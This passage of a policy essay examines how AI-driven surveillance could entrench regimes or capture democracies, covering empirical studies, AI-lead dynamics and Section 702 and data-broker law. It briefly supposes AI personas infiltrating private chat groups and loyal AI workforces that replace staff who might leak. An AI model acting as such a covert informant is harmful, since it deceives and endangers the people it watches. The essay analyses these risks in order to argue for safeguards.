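The weather also provided a way to test whether the technology worked. Weather that usually led to unrest led to less of it in prefectures whose security agencies had already bought more AI. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, which makes it less likely that local wealth or enthusiasm for technology explains the result. Police forces that bought more AI later hired fewer staff, with a larger share in skilled desk jobs. The companies also benefited, having produced about 49% more software products two years after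 their first contract from an area with high unrest.

News reports may miss incidents that censors hide, although Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in sensitivity. Security agencies also bought more cameras after unrest, so some of the effect may come from the cameras. The researchers do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI, and their data predate current language models.

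*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes how, even with better software, a regime that wants its system to miss fewer threats has to accept more false alarms. Citizens also adapt to surveillance, and officials have reasons to manipulate the figures they report.

People are less likely to organise if they don't trust one another. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compares places on opposite sides of East Germany's internal district borders, where otherwise similar populations had lived with different numbers of Stasi informants. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched places trusted one another and institutions less. They also earned less, were more often unemployed and were less likely to be self-employed.

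This comparison works only if the places on each side of a border were otherwise alike. Some of the distrust may also have come later, because from 1992 people could read their Stasi files and learn which friends had informed on them. Cameras might damage trust less than informants did, because they don't give people a reason to suspect their friends. The AI personas that Ball imagines joining private chat groups would bring that suspicion back.

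Surveillance can also change behaviour in a democracy. In 2016 the legal scholar Jonathon Penney published a study of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. Views fell by about 20% after Snowden revealed the NSA's surveillance in June 2013, although reading the articles was legal and nobody had threatened the readers. Some of the fall may reflect fading interest in terrorism after the Boston Marathon bombing two months earlier. Avoiding an encyclopaedia article is also much less serious than staying away from a protest.

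### Firmer autocracies and captured democracies

The Chinese and East German studies measure surveillance by states that had no competitive elections or independent courts. They are good evidence that surveillance can strengthen an autocracy or leave lasting damage. No comparable study measures the use of AI to capture a working democracy from within. Montesinos came close to capturing one, but he used phone taps and cash. In Greece, Poland and the United States, surveillance reached opposition politicians, reporters or overseers, but enough other checks survived to expose it.

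These cases may make democracies look safer than they are, because a completely successful scheme would still be secret. *From Democracies to Autocracies* found features that enable authoritarian practices in AI systems used by both democracies and autocracies, contrary to its expectation that these features would differ between types of government. A democracy can therefore have the tools needed to capture it even if no one has used them that way.

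Having many checks protects a democracy only if they can fail separately. Suppose each of the six checks in the table has a 30% chance of uncovering an abuse, independently of the others. There is then an 88% chance that at least one will. If surveillance cut each chance to 10%, the combined chance would fall to 47%. Someone who committed ten such abuses would still almost certainly be caught at least once. But if all six checks relied on the same agency's records, and the agency had falsified them, every check could miss all ten.

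Another reason the Chinese results may not carry over to democracies is that facial recognition helps police find people in a crowd, whereas capturing a democracy may require leverage over only a few judges, legislators and editors. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that AI's effects depend heavily on a country's existing institutions, the strength of its civil society and how it adopts the technology.

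### Citizens who watch the government

AI analysis also helps the people who check the government. In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) argues that citizens could use AI to compare politicians' claims with the evidence and with the politicians' earlier statements. Politicians who expected this might make fewer dubious claims. Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 people, in which those who used AI to research political questions became better at telling true information from false. Ordinary internet searches helped about as much, so the experiment doesn't show that AI informs voters better than search engines do.

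Citizens can also use software to monitor how politicians spend public money. In 2016 a group of Brazilian activists started Operação Serenata de Amor. Its program, Rosie, examines the expenses claims of members of parliament and publishes the suspicious ones. Few volunteers would have the patience to read so many receipts. But Rosie can examine only what parliament publishes, so it can't detect bribes, which don't appear in expenses claims.

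Page says the good outcome requires AI models that serve their users and AI companies with little power to slant the answers. Otherwise citizens would be like the ministry with the slanted feed. He also describes a bad outcome, in which an authoritarian state assigns an AI agent to watch each citizen.

Both sides can buy cheap analysis, so the balance depends mainly on what data each side can get and whether it can study that data in private. Current AI would have helped the Senate's investigators a great deal. If a page is about 650 tokens, a model could read all 6.2 million pages for about $2,000 at the price used in the Stasi example. But the investigators would have needed the CIA's permission to run the model on the CIA's network, where the agency could have recorded every question. Having a complete copy of the documents on their own computer would have removed most of the agency's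 advantage over them.

People also need the power to act on what they learn from the analysis. In Brazil, voters can remove a politician whose expenses look suspicious. A Chinese citizen with the same software can't do this, and may attract police attention by using the software. So the weaker a country's elections, courts and newspapers are, the more cheap analysis is likely to favor its government over its citizens.

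Researchers could test which effect is stronger by measuring how long abuses stay hidden. The CIA's search of the Senate's files became public within two months, while the agency's ownership of Crypto AG stayed secret for almost fifty years. If that delay grew in countries whose governments monitor their officials with AI, and shrank in countries that give overseers their own copies of the records, that would be good evidence that control of the data determines which effect is stronger. The measure would still miss abuses that nobody ever discovered.

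## Whether an information lead can be made permanent

A holder that has weakened the courts and the press still has to stay ahead of its rivals. If another state or company builds an equally good feed within a year, the first holder loses most of its leverage over that rival, and its clients can switch to the new feed. Whether the holder can lock in its power depends partly on whether its lead grows or shrinks.

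### The feedback loops

Economists have mostly studied a loop that starts with clients. More clients send more questions and documents, which the holder uses to improve the feed, and the better feed attracts more clients. Google's search engine is the usual example. It handled about 80% of American searches in 2009 and nearly 90% in 2020, and a US judge found in 2024 that it received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined. But Google also paid Apple and others billions of dollars to be the default search engine, so data alone didn't keep it ahead.

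*Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) argues that the loop may be weaker for chatbots, because people can easily tell a good chatbot from a bad one but may not notice when search results get slightly worse. An intelligence feed is probably more like a search engine in this respect. A ministry may wait years to learn whether a forecast was right, and it never sees the warnings that a better feed would have given.

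The holder can also spend its profits on collecting more information, although rivals with the same information would cut its trading profits sharply. Extra data usually brings diminishing returns. In a simple survey, halving the error takes four times as many answers. But a small improvement can matter a lot when companies compete for the users they learn from. In the simulations in *The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (2019), even a small head start in data led to a large difference in market share. According to *Competing Bandits* (2020), a company that experiments in order to learn can serve its users worse in the meantime and lose them, leaving it with nobody to learn from.

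A feed can also warn its holder about challengers. In 2013 Facebook bought Onavo, whose free app recorded which other apps people used. Internal documents that the British parliament published in 2018 showed that Facebook had used Onavo's data to track the rapid growth of WhatsApp, which it bought in 2014 for $19 billion. A state could arrest its challengers instead of buying them out. But even with early warning, Facebook didn't stop TikTok. In November 2025 a US judge ruled that regulators had failed to prove that Facebook's owner, Meta, still had a monopoly.

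In the last loop, a regime replaces staff who might defect or leak with loyal AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that the regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies to keep it loyal. The regime would then have to choose between keeping that model, which would gradually fall behind rivals' models, and adopting a new one, whose loyalty it would have to test again.

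Suppose 1,000 people know about an abuse, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing it in any year. The abuse would stay secret for about ten years on average. If AI did the work of all but 50 of them, the average would rise to about 200 years. But victims, hackers and foreign spies can also expose an abuse. If they add a 5% chance of exposure each year, the same automation raises the average only from about seven years to 18.

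### Above or below one

A simple model shows what the loops have to achieve. Suppose the holder starts six months ahead of its nearest rival, and its lead changes by the same factor, m, every year. After n years the lead in months is

6mⁿ

If a six-month lead grows by 20% a year, it reaches about 15 months after five years and about three years after ten. If it shrinks by 20% a year, it falls to about two months after five years and three weeks after ten. People who expect lock-in think the lead will grow each year, while people who expect rivals to catch up think it will shrink.

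*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) has a more detailed model of the client loop, in which a company's stock of useful data, D, changes at the rate

ηQ − μD

Here Q is how much customers use the company's AI, η is how efficiently the company turns that use into training data, and μ is how fast old data loses its value. In the model, a threshold separates outcomes where several companies survive from outcomes where one company takes the market.

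A simplified version shows where such a threshold comes from. Suppose each extra unit of data attracts enough clients to bring in another k units a year. A lead in data then changes each year by the factor

m = e^(k − μ)

If μ is 0.5, m is about 1.2 when k is 0.7 and about 0.8 when k is 0.3. The lead grows only if k is greater than μ, meaning that extra data attracts new data faster than the old data goes out of date. Nobody has published an estimate of k for an intelligence feed.

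A lead can also last without growing. If m is 0.8 but the holder gains a new advantage worth 1.2 months every year, perhaps from a new satellite or informant, its lead will stay at six months indefinitely. A steady supply of new secrets may therefore be enough for lock-in.

### Leads in AI models

The best measurements of m concern AI models, because researchers regularly compare closed models, which people can use only through the company that made them, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index of capability. For each day from January to May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and measured how long ago a clearly better closed model had first appeared. The average was four months. It rises to six if an open-weight model counts as having caught up only when its score is higher. In October 2025, Epoch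 AI estimated that the lag had averaged three months since January 2023.

The true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimise them more heavily for public ones. Companies also don't always release their best closed models.

The evidence on hacking skills is mixed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. A long simulated attack cost about $1.19 with one of the open-weight models it tested, compared with about $85 with the closed models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model in AISI's tests, was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.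 In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, on a different set of tests.

According to the newsletter Interconnects AI, the general gap has stayed between roughly three and seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. This suggests that m has been close to one for AI models. Someone who built a rival feed could analyse its data with software about as good as what the leader had half a year earlier.

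Laggards keep up partly by using what the leaders make. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho examines whether this can make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing power. Laggards can copy ideas, and academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But leaders can copy ideas too. Laggards can also train their models on the answers of better ones, which Ho thinks may let them use several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. This works only while the leaders let others use their best models, and a leader that wanted to protect its position could withdraw that access.

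Inside information about AI companies also seems to lose its value quickly. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), estimate that for a well-connected researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, the safety-relevant information from a job at a leading company would be worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The number is a guess, although the company staff they asked gave similar answers. Rumours reach outsiders, and competition pushes companies to release new models soon after training them. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and Buck and Anders doubt that it could wait that long now.

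They expect the advantage to grow again if one company pulls far ahead, because it would then face less pressure to release anything. This could happen if AI takes over AI research, since the first company to automate it might improve its systems so quickly that others never catch up. 80,000 Hours also considers the possibility that this burst of progress would stall and let others catch up. Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that when progress speeds up, the same gap in months becomes a much larger gap in capability.

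*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* has a toy example of this, in which two economies follow the same path but one is always a fixed time ahead. If the economies grow at a constant rate, the leader stays the same number of times larger. But suppose growth keeps accelerating, so that an economy's size at time t is e^(t²), and the leader is one unit of time ahead. The ratio between them is

e^((t + 1)²) / e^(t²) = e^(2t + 1)

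The leader's economy is about 20 times larger at t = 1 and about 150 times larger at t = 2, though its lead in time hasn't changed. A holder could therefore become dominant even if m never rose above one. This is the best argument that a lead in AI could become permanent, but it depends on a long period of accelerating growth that nobody has observed. The measured lags don't yet show the leaders pulling away, but they wouldn't include a lead that existed only inside a company.

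### Leads in data

A lead in exclusive data should last longer than a lead in models, unless the data goes out of date, because rivals can copy a method but can't go back and record last year's phone calls.

*Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (2022) describes a way to measure how fast data loses value. Researchers train a model on old data, test it on current data, and then find out how much current data would have produced an equally good model. If a million old documents are as useful as 300,000 new ones, the old data has kept 30% of its value. *Time and the Value of Data* (2022) used the task of predicting the next word in a text and found that the loss of value was economically significant. It argues that adding old data can even make a model less accurate, so a large stock of old data is a weaker barrier to new competitors than managers often believe.

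This applies best to forecasting. The location of a missile launcher may be useless within an hour, but evidence of a judge's affair can still end her career twenty years later. An archive of private lives might even become more useful as the people in it get promoted. A new rival could match the holder's current coverage within a few years and still know nothing about what today's ministers did as students.

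Commercial satellites show how a monopoly on current data can end. For almost 40 years after the first successful American spy satellite in 1960, only a few governments had very sharp pictures from orbit. A French company began selling ten-metre resolution images in 1986, and an American company launched a satellite with a resolution of about one metre in 1999. In 2021 researchers in California used commercial images to find about 120 missile silos under construction in western China. The monopoly ended partly because the technology became cheaper and partly because the US government allowed American companies to sell such pictures in response to foreign competition. The government can still persuade companies to stop selling them, as it did with Planet Labs during the war with Iran.

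Targets can also cut off the supply of data. After the Snowden leaks, technology companies encrypted far more of their traffic, and by April 2016 WhatsApp had encrypted the messages of more than a billion people. That month James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, said the leaks had brought the spread of encryption forward by seven years. He was complaining about the damage and may have exaggerated it, but the agencies clearly lost a great deal of access because of one leak.

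Other secrets have lasted for decades. About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the centre of British codebreaking, by early 1945, but most of the British public first heard about its success against German ciphers in 1974. Its staff believed in their work, which may not be true of people who help to blackmail judges. The Crypto AG operation lasted even longer, and very few people knew the truth about it.

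### Hayek's objection

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central authority could gather all the knowledge an economy needs. Much of it consists of short-lived local facts, such as which ship is about to sail half empty. Prices let people respond to such facts without knowing them. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers who have never heard of the mine use less tin. On this view, a worldwide feed would always miss most of what matters, and people with local knowledge would keep finding ways to outdo its holder.

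AI weakens the argument where local facts leave records. A port's computers record that a ship is half empty, and a model could read the records of every port each morning. But a mechanic may not be able to explain how she knows that an engine is about to fail, and no one can collect a shopkeeper's decision about next month's stock before he has made it.

The holder also doesn't need to run an economy to have leverage. Montesinos needed 17 members of Congress to change the balance of power in Peru, and he could learn what each of them wanted without knowing market prices. Hayek's argument is therefore much better evidence that a holder would plan an economy badly than that it would lose its leverage. The argument also gives the holder a reason to leave markets alone, because market prices are one of the feed's best sources of information, and they would no longer serve that purpose if the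 holder's officials set them.

### Frightened subordinates

Rulers who punish people for bad news tend to stop hearing it. In 1958, during China's Great Leap Forward, local officials competed to report enormous harvests, and the government announced a grain crop of 375 million tonnes when the real figure was about 200 million. The state kept taking grain from the villages and exporting some of it, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. The economist Ronald Wintrobe used the term "dictator's dilemma" for a related problem, which is that a ruler can know less about what people really think as they become more afraid.

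A feed could solve part of this problem, because satellites and models can estimate a harvest without relying on officials who might distort their reports to protect their careers. But the engineers who train a model have careers to protect too, and may hesitate to deliver one that shows the leader is unpopular. The people being watched will also write what they think is safe, so the model may learn mainly what they pretend to think. The ruler can check harvest predictions against the grain that arrives each autumn, but uprisings are too rare to test predictions about them in the same way.

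Even accurate information may not save a regime. In September 1989 the Stasi reported that many members of East Germany's ruling party had lost faith in its leadership, and the Berlin Wall opened two months later. Mao Zedong was badly misinformed during China's famine but still led the country until his death in 1976. Fear probably makes a ruler's decisions worse for everyone else, but it doesn't necessarily shorten the ruler's time in power.

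### Whether rival feeds protect citizens

If m stays near one, there will probably be several feeds of similar quality. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* argues that two or three competitors can sometimes be enough to check a dominant company. Such competition helps clients most, because a ministry that distrusts one feed can compare it with another or threaten to leave. It helps citizens whose records are in the feeds less, because they aren't customers and can't make that threat.

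Competition may not guarantee clients good service. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (2022) models platforms that learn from their users. When there are many users, the quality they receive can settle anywhere between what a platform could offer after learning from one user and what it could offer after learning from all of them. In the model, giving every platform the same data doesn't solve this problem, partly because of free-riding.

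Early spy satellites made it harder for the United States and the Soviet Union to surprise each other. In 1972 the two governments agreed not to interfere with the satellites that each used to check whether the other was obeying their arms treaties. Citizens of both countries benefited if this made war less likely. But the US government didn't publicly admit until 1978 that it photographed other countries from orbit, and neither government let its own citizens use the pictures to check what it told them.

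Rival holders might expose each other's abuses, which would help citizens more. Suppose one holder learns that another has bribed judges. It would gain 5 by publishing this but lose 20 when the other retaliated by publishing its secrets. Both will then keep quiet, much as Montesinos and the politicians he filmed did. More rivals make such a truce harder to maintain. If each rival independently has a 10% chance of exposing an abuse in a given year, five rivals have a 41% chance of exposing at least one. But each rival is also another organisation watching the public. Citizens gain most from a rival that has little to hide, or that must answer to a court or parliament the others don't control.

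### Leads that rest on law

The holder of an information lead may have better models than its rivals, better data, or the legal power to make others hand over data. These advantages wear away for different reasons.

| Advantage | What wears it away | How long it has lasted |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | Copying, staff who change jobs, training on a leader's answers | About three to seven months over open-weight models since early 2025 |
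| Current data | New events, encryption, rival collectors | From minutes to decades |
| Archives of private lives | Leaks, and the deaths of the people in them | Often decades |
| Legal power to compel access | Votes, court rulings, national borders | Until someone with authority ends it |

Competitors can do little about a lead that comes from the legal power to compel companies to hand over data. A company with a better model than the NSA's still can't order a telephone network to hand over its customers' messages. Another state can pass a similar law, but the law won't reach companies and records outside its jurisdiction. Section 702 dates from 2008, and Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. It lapsed in June 2026, but collection continued under the court's existing approval.

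A government with such powers can also make up for weaknesses elsewhere. It can require companies to hand over records it failed to collect itself, and it can try to force an AI developer to cooperate, as the US Department of War reportedly threatened to do to Anthropic. A company that loses its lead in models or data has no comparable way to get it back.

A legislature can vote to take away the holder's legal powers faster than anyone could take away its archive or trained models. But the holder could use its intelligence feed to influence that vote, and in a closely divided chamber it would need leverage over only a few members to keep its powers.

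## Laws on collecting, buying and searching data

Removing a holder's legal power to collect data may achieve little by itself, because an agency that can't intercept a record may still be able to buy it, get it from another department or find it in an old archive. The law can intervene at six points.

| Point | What a law can require | What this makes harder for a feed's holder |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Court approval, or a specific target | Covering whole populations |
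| Purchase | A warrant for records that police would need one to demand | Buying what it may not collect |
| Joining databases | A separate legal reason for each combination | Building a profile of a person |
| Searching | A warrant, or at least a written reason and a log | Looking for something to use against a particular person |
| Retention | Deletion after a fixed time | Keeping compromising material until its subject becomes important |
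| Disclosure | Limits on who receives results, and notice to defendants and the public | Using what it knows in secret |

All of these rules depend on a holder that obeys the law or fears the consequences of breaking it.

### How Section 702 works

Under Section 702, an agency may target only foreigners who are probably outside the United States and are likely to have or exchange foreign intelligence. It doesn't have to suspect them of a crime. The surveillance court has approved four subjects: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, the drug trade. A foreign trade minister could therefore qualify. The court reviews the subjects and the procedures once a year, but the agencies choose the targets themselves.

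The NSA or the FBI then selects a phone number or email address that the target uses, and an American company has to hand over the messages. ODNI stresses that the law forbids bulk collection, since analysts must justify each target in writing. But since ODNI began publishing the number of targets, it has grown every year except 2020. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center, a New York policy institute, told Congress that a 2024 law had also vastly expanded the range of companies the government can compel to help.

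When a target writes to an American, the agency gets both sides of the conversation. The government has never published an estimate of how many Americans' messages it holds. If each target had exchanged messages with two Americans, and no two targets shared a contact, the 2025 total would be about 700,000 Americans.

Agencies can search these messages for a particular American without a warrant. Each can search only its own copy, and the FBI received messages from about 3% of targets in 2025, or roughly 10,600. FBI staff must write down a reason for the search, get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and keep a record of the search term. The search must be likely to find foreign intelligence, and since 2024 the FBI has had very little power to search for evidence of ordinary crimes. Under these rules, an official who searched for a judge's messages hoping to find an affair would be breaking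 the law and would leave a record of the search.

After about five years, agencies generally have to delete messages that nobody has reviewed, but they can keep what they judge to be foreign intelligence. A strict time limit would do a lot to stop a holder of the data from saving a law student's secrets until she became a judge. However, if AI reviewed every message as it arrived, an agency might claim that it had no unreviewed messages to delete.

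The government also has to tell criminal defendants when it plans to use evidence from this kind of surveillance. ODNI counted only six such proceedings in 2025, including cases under related powers. This rule could expose a selective prosecution, but it doesn't help people when an official uses their secrets outside court.

### The ruling of 17 March

The search rules work only if the software applies them to every way of searching the data. In August 2024 the Justice Department learned that the FBI had a filter that let staff find Americans' messages without recording a reason or getting approval, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026). The department reported that it had switched the filter off in early 2025.

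On 17 March 2026, the surveillance court approved another year of collection but objected to similar filters. These let an analyst narrow the results of a broad search to messages to or from one American. The agencies hadn't treated this narrowing as a search for that person, but the court decided that it was and ordered them to rebuild the filters, according to press reports summarised in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The Justice Department reportedly appealed, and no outcome is public.

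The public knows about the ruling only because the *New York Times* revealed it on 9 April. The law gave the government 180 days, until 13 September, to publish the ruling or a summary of its legal conclusions, but the government missed the deadline. In October two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff, demanded the ruling and the names of the officials responsible for the delay. The ruling was still secret in early December.

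Without it, nobody outside the government can properly assess the agencies' compliance figures. A government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), put the FBI's compliance at 98.9% for the searches its overseers had reviewed. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, later claimed more than 99%, as quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*. But auditors can review only the searches they know about. If 98.9% of the FBI's 7,413 recorded search terms in 2025 followed the rules, about 80 did not. If staff had also run 1,000 searches through a filter without the required approval, the true rate would be about 87%. The 1,000 is invented because the real number is unknown.

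AI could make it easier to learn about Americans from collected messages without searching for them by name. If a model reads all of a foreign target's messages and writes a paragraph about each person he talks to, an analyst could read a profile of an American without anyone having typed her name. A rule that covers only typed searches would miss this, so the law would have to cover any step that singles out an American's messages, whether a person or a model takes it.

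### The votes, the lapse and the attempts at renewal

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026, but Congress moved the date to June. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a bill to extend it for three years. The bill would have added monthly reviews of the FBI's searches for Americans and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules, but apparently no warrant requirement. It would also have banned the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against considering the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

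President Trump then lost some of Section 702's most reliable supporters by choosing Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as acting director of national intelligence. On 11 June the House rejected a short extension of the law by 218 votes to 198. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a strong supporter of the law, said that giving Pulte access to it was like putting "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old", according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). His objection suggests that even supporters backed the program partly because they trusted the person in charge.

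The law lapsed on 12 June, but existing court orders remain in force until they expire. Himes warned that no court had ruled on whether companies still had to comply. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) cites a precedent helpful to the government, a 2008 ruling that orders issued under an earlier surveillance law remained valid after that law expired. In November Jay Clayton, by then the director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection.

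The Brennan Center calculates that collection under Section 702 can continue until 17 March 2027. Without a new law, the government would then generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target was a foreign power or its agent. Agencies had only 606 targets under such orders in 2025, compared with almost 350,000 under Section 702, so the change would greatly reduce what they could get from American companies. They could still intercept foreigners' messages abroad under Executive Order 12333, which requires no court approval. In June two Republican committee chairmen urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill any gap.

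Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which gave supporters of renewal a reason to hurry. Himes said the new Congress would pass "a very different 702". *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, wanted to attach renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said renewal could pass in 2026 only as part of a larger bill. Another senior Democrat, Dick Durbin, doubted it could pass at all that year.

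A coalition of 27 groups objected that members who wanted a warrant requirement would have to vote against the whole defence bill. On 3 December the Senate's majority leader, John Thune, started the process for a vote on a package that would fund the government and might include the defence bill, according to *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026). As of 4 December the text was not public, so it was unclear whether the package would include Section 702.

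### Whether searches should need a warrant

The agencies argue that they don't need permission to read what they have already lawfully collected. *Section 702*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares this to a tax fraud investigation, in which the FBI doesn't need a warrant to get the suspect's tax returns from the tax authority. The surveillance court has repeatedly agreed with the agencies, but other courts have been less sure. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that searching the database for information about an American raises a constitutional question separate from the one about collecting it. A judge in Brooklyn later ruled that the FBI had violated a US resident's rights by searching for his messages without a warrant, but she still allowed the evidence.

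The practical argument against requiring a warrant is that it would slow searches and make little sense for some of the people searched for. To get a warrant, an agency normally needs evidence of wrongdoing or of work for a foreign power, which it often lacks at the start of an investigation and will never have if the American is a hacker's intended victim. At least 786 of the FBI's search terms in 2025, about a tenth, were mainly meant to protect the person they named. Just over half concerned people already under investigation, for whom a warrant might be easier to get.

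Supporters also say the existing rules are working. The FBI used 57,094 search terms about Americans in the year to November 2023 and 5,518 the following year, though the second figure excludes searches made through the filter. Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board worried that the FBI had become too cautious and might miss threats, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The board should have five members but had only one, because President Trump removed three in January 2025.

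Reformers reply that the FBI has misused the database on a large scale. A court opinion made public in 2023 reported more than 278,000 improper searches. According to the Brennan Center, officials searched without a proper reason for the messages of protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. These are the people the holder of a feed would most want to influence, but the public record doesn't show that anyone used the results for blackmail.

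A judge's approval does not guarantee that a surveillance application is accurate. The surveillance court approved wiretaps on Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, based on applications containing 17 significant errors and omissions. Locke Step argues in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* that this case supports requiring warrants, because an inspector could find the errors only by checking sworn applications line by line, and a search log contains much less to check.

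In April 2024 the US House rejected, on a 212–212 tie, an amendment that would have required a warrant to search intercepted communications for Americans' messages. Its exceptions for emergencies and consent would have covered many cyberattack victims. Britain already has a similar rule. Its agencies can intercept foreign communications in bulk, but to pick out the content of messages from someone in the British Isles they need a further warrant, issued by a minister and approved by a judicial commissioner. The British legal test is easier to meet than the American one, so this doesn't prove that a US warrant would cause no delays, but it does show that an intelligence service can operate with this kind of rule.

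A warrant requirement would mainly protect Americans from officials seeking leverage over them, since an official would have to give a judge a reason for looking someone up. It would hardly affect how much the agencies collect, or what whoever controls the feed could learn about foreign ministers and markets. It also wouldn't help much while staff can reach the same messages through a filter that records nothing. Complete logs that the agency can't alter may therefore matter more than the warrant.

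### Buying data without a warrant

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of someone's location records. Some agencies have concluded that they can still buy similar records from brokers, because brokers sell them voluntarily. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it didn't think the ruling required a warrant for data it bought. In a letter made public in 2024, the NSA confirmed that it bought some records of Americans' internet connections.

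In a 2022 report, advisers to the director of national intelligence warned that commercial data in the wrong hands could facilitate blackmail. The Federal Trade Commission's settlement with the location broker Gravy Analytics restricted the company's sale of sensitive location data but still made an exception for some national security and law enforcement uses.

The main bill to end such purchases, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would stop police and intelligence agencies from buying records that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. Civil liberties groups asked Congress in November 2026 to close this loophole as part of any renewal of Section 702. According to the news digest *IC Oversight & Authorities* (2026), about 40 former officials, including the former CIA director John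 Brennan, had opposed combining the two issues. They called the data-broker proposals "fundamentally distinct from FISA", the surveillance law that contains Section 702.

Limits on searching intercepts and limits on buying data work differently, but treating them separately would leave a gap. An agency that needed a warrant to search its intercepts for an American could still buy her location history and web browsing records. For a feed that covers a country's own citizens, a ban on purchases might matter more than the warrant requirement, since brokers sell records about people who have never contacted a foreign target.

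Some narrower laws have passed. In 2025 Montana became the first state to bar its police from buying such data without a warrant. A 2024 federal law prohibits brokers from giving sensitive data about Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, which limits those countries' intelligence feeds but not the US government's. Californians can now use a single request to ask every registered broker to delete their data, and brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026.

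A warrant rule for the government doesn't stop a company from buying the same records. California's approach is the most useful against a private holder because no later buyer can get a deleted record. But people have to request the deletion, and it doesn't remove copies that brokers have already sold.

### Joining government databases

The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies to share a person's records with other agencies without that person's consent. Congress passed the law after the Watergate scandal, partly because Congress feared that computers would let the government combine everything it knew about someone. A 1988 amendment requires written agreements and internal review before agencies match certain databases, for example to check who qualifies for benefits.

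Both laws have large exceptions. An agency can share records for a "routine use" compatible with the purpose it collected them for, if it publishes a notice. The matching rules don't cover counterintelligence or many criminal investigations.

President Trump weakened the separation between agencies' data in March 2025, when he signed an executive order directing agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data. Members of Elon Musk's government efficiency team had already sought access to Social Security records, which cover almost everyone in the country. A judge blocked most of this access, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court allowed it while the case continued. In January 2026 the government told the court that team members had shared data through an outside server that the Social Security Administration had not approved.

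A separate law gives tax records stronger protection. In 2025 the tax authority agreed to help immigration officers find people. The officers asked for roughly 1.3 million addresses and received about 47,000. One judge refused to block the agreement in May. Another halted the sharing in November, finding that the tax authority had probably broken the law, but by then the officers already had the addresses. A court can order an agency to delete a file, but undoing what officials have learned from it is much harder.

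Limits on joining databases make it harder to turn scattered records into leverage. But laws that regulate the matching of whole databases may not suit AI. A model with a login to ten systems could query each one about the same person and combine the results into a single report, without anyone merging the databases. A modern rule would have to limit which systems one user or model can consult for the same purpose.

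### National security exemptions in Europe and Britain

The EU's AI Act bans some practices that would help build a worldwide intelligence feed, such as creating a facial recognition database by indiscriminately copying faces from the internet or camera footage. But Article 2 exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the operator is a public agency or a private company, such as an intelligence service's contractor. If the police use the same system to investigate ordinary crime, the Act applies to that use.

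The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, has a similar gap. Countries don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. The convention excludes national defence altogether.

European courts have partly filled these gaps through privacy law. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that EU law applies when a government forces phone and internet companies to hand over data, even for national security. The ruling limits this compulsory collection more than it limits what an agency collects with its own equipment. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's earlier system of bulk interception had violated privacy rights, partly because no independent body had approved the interception. The court did not forbid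 bulk interception itself.

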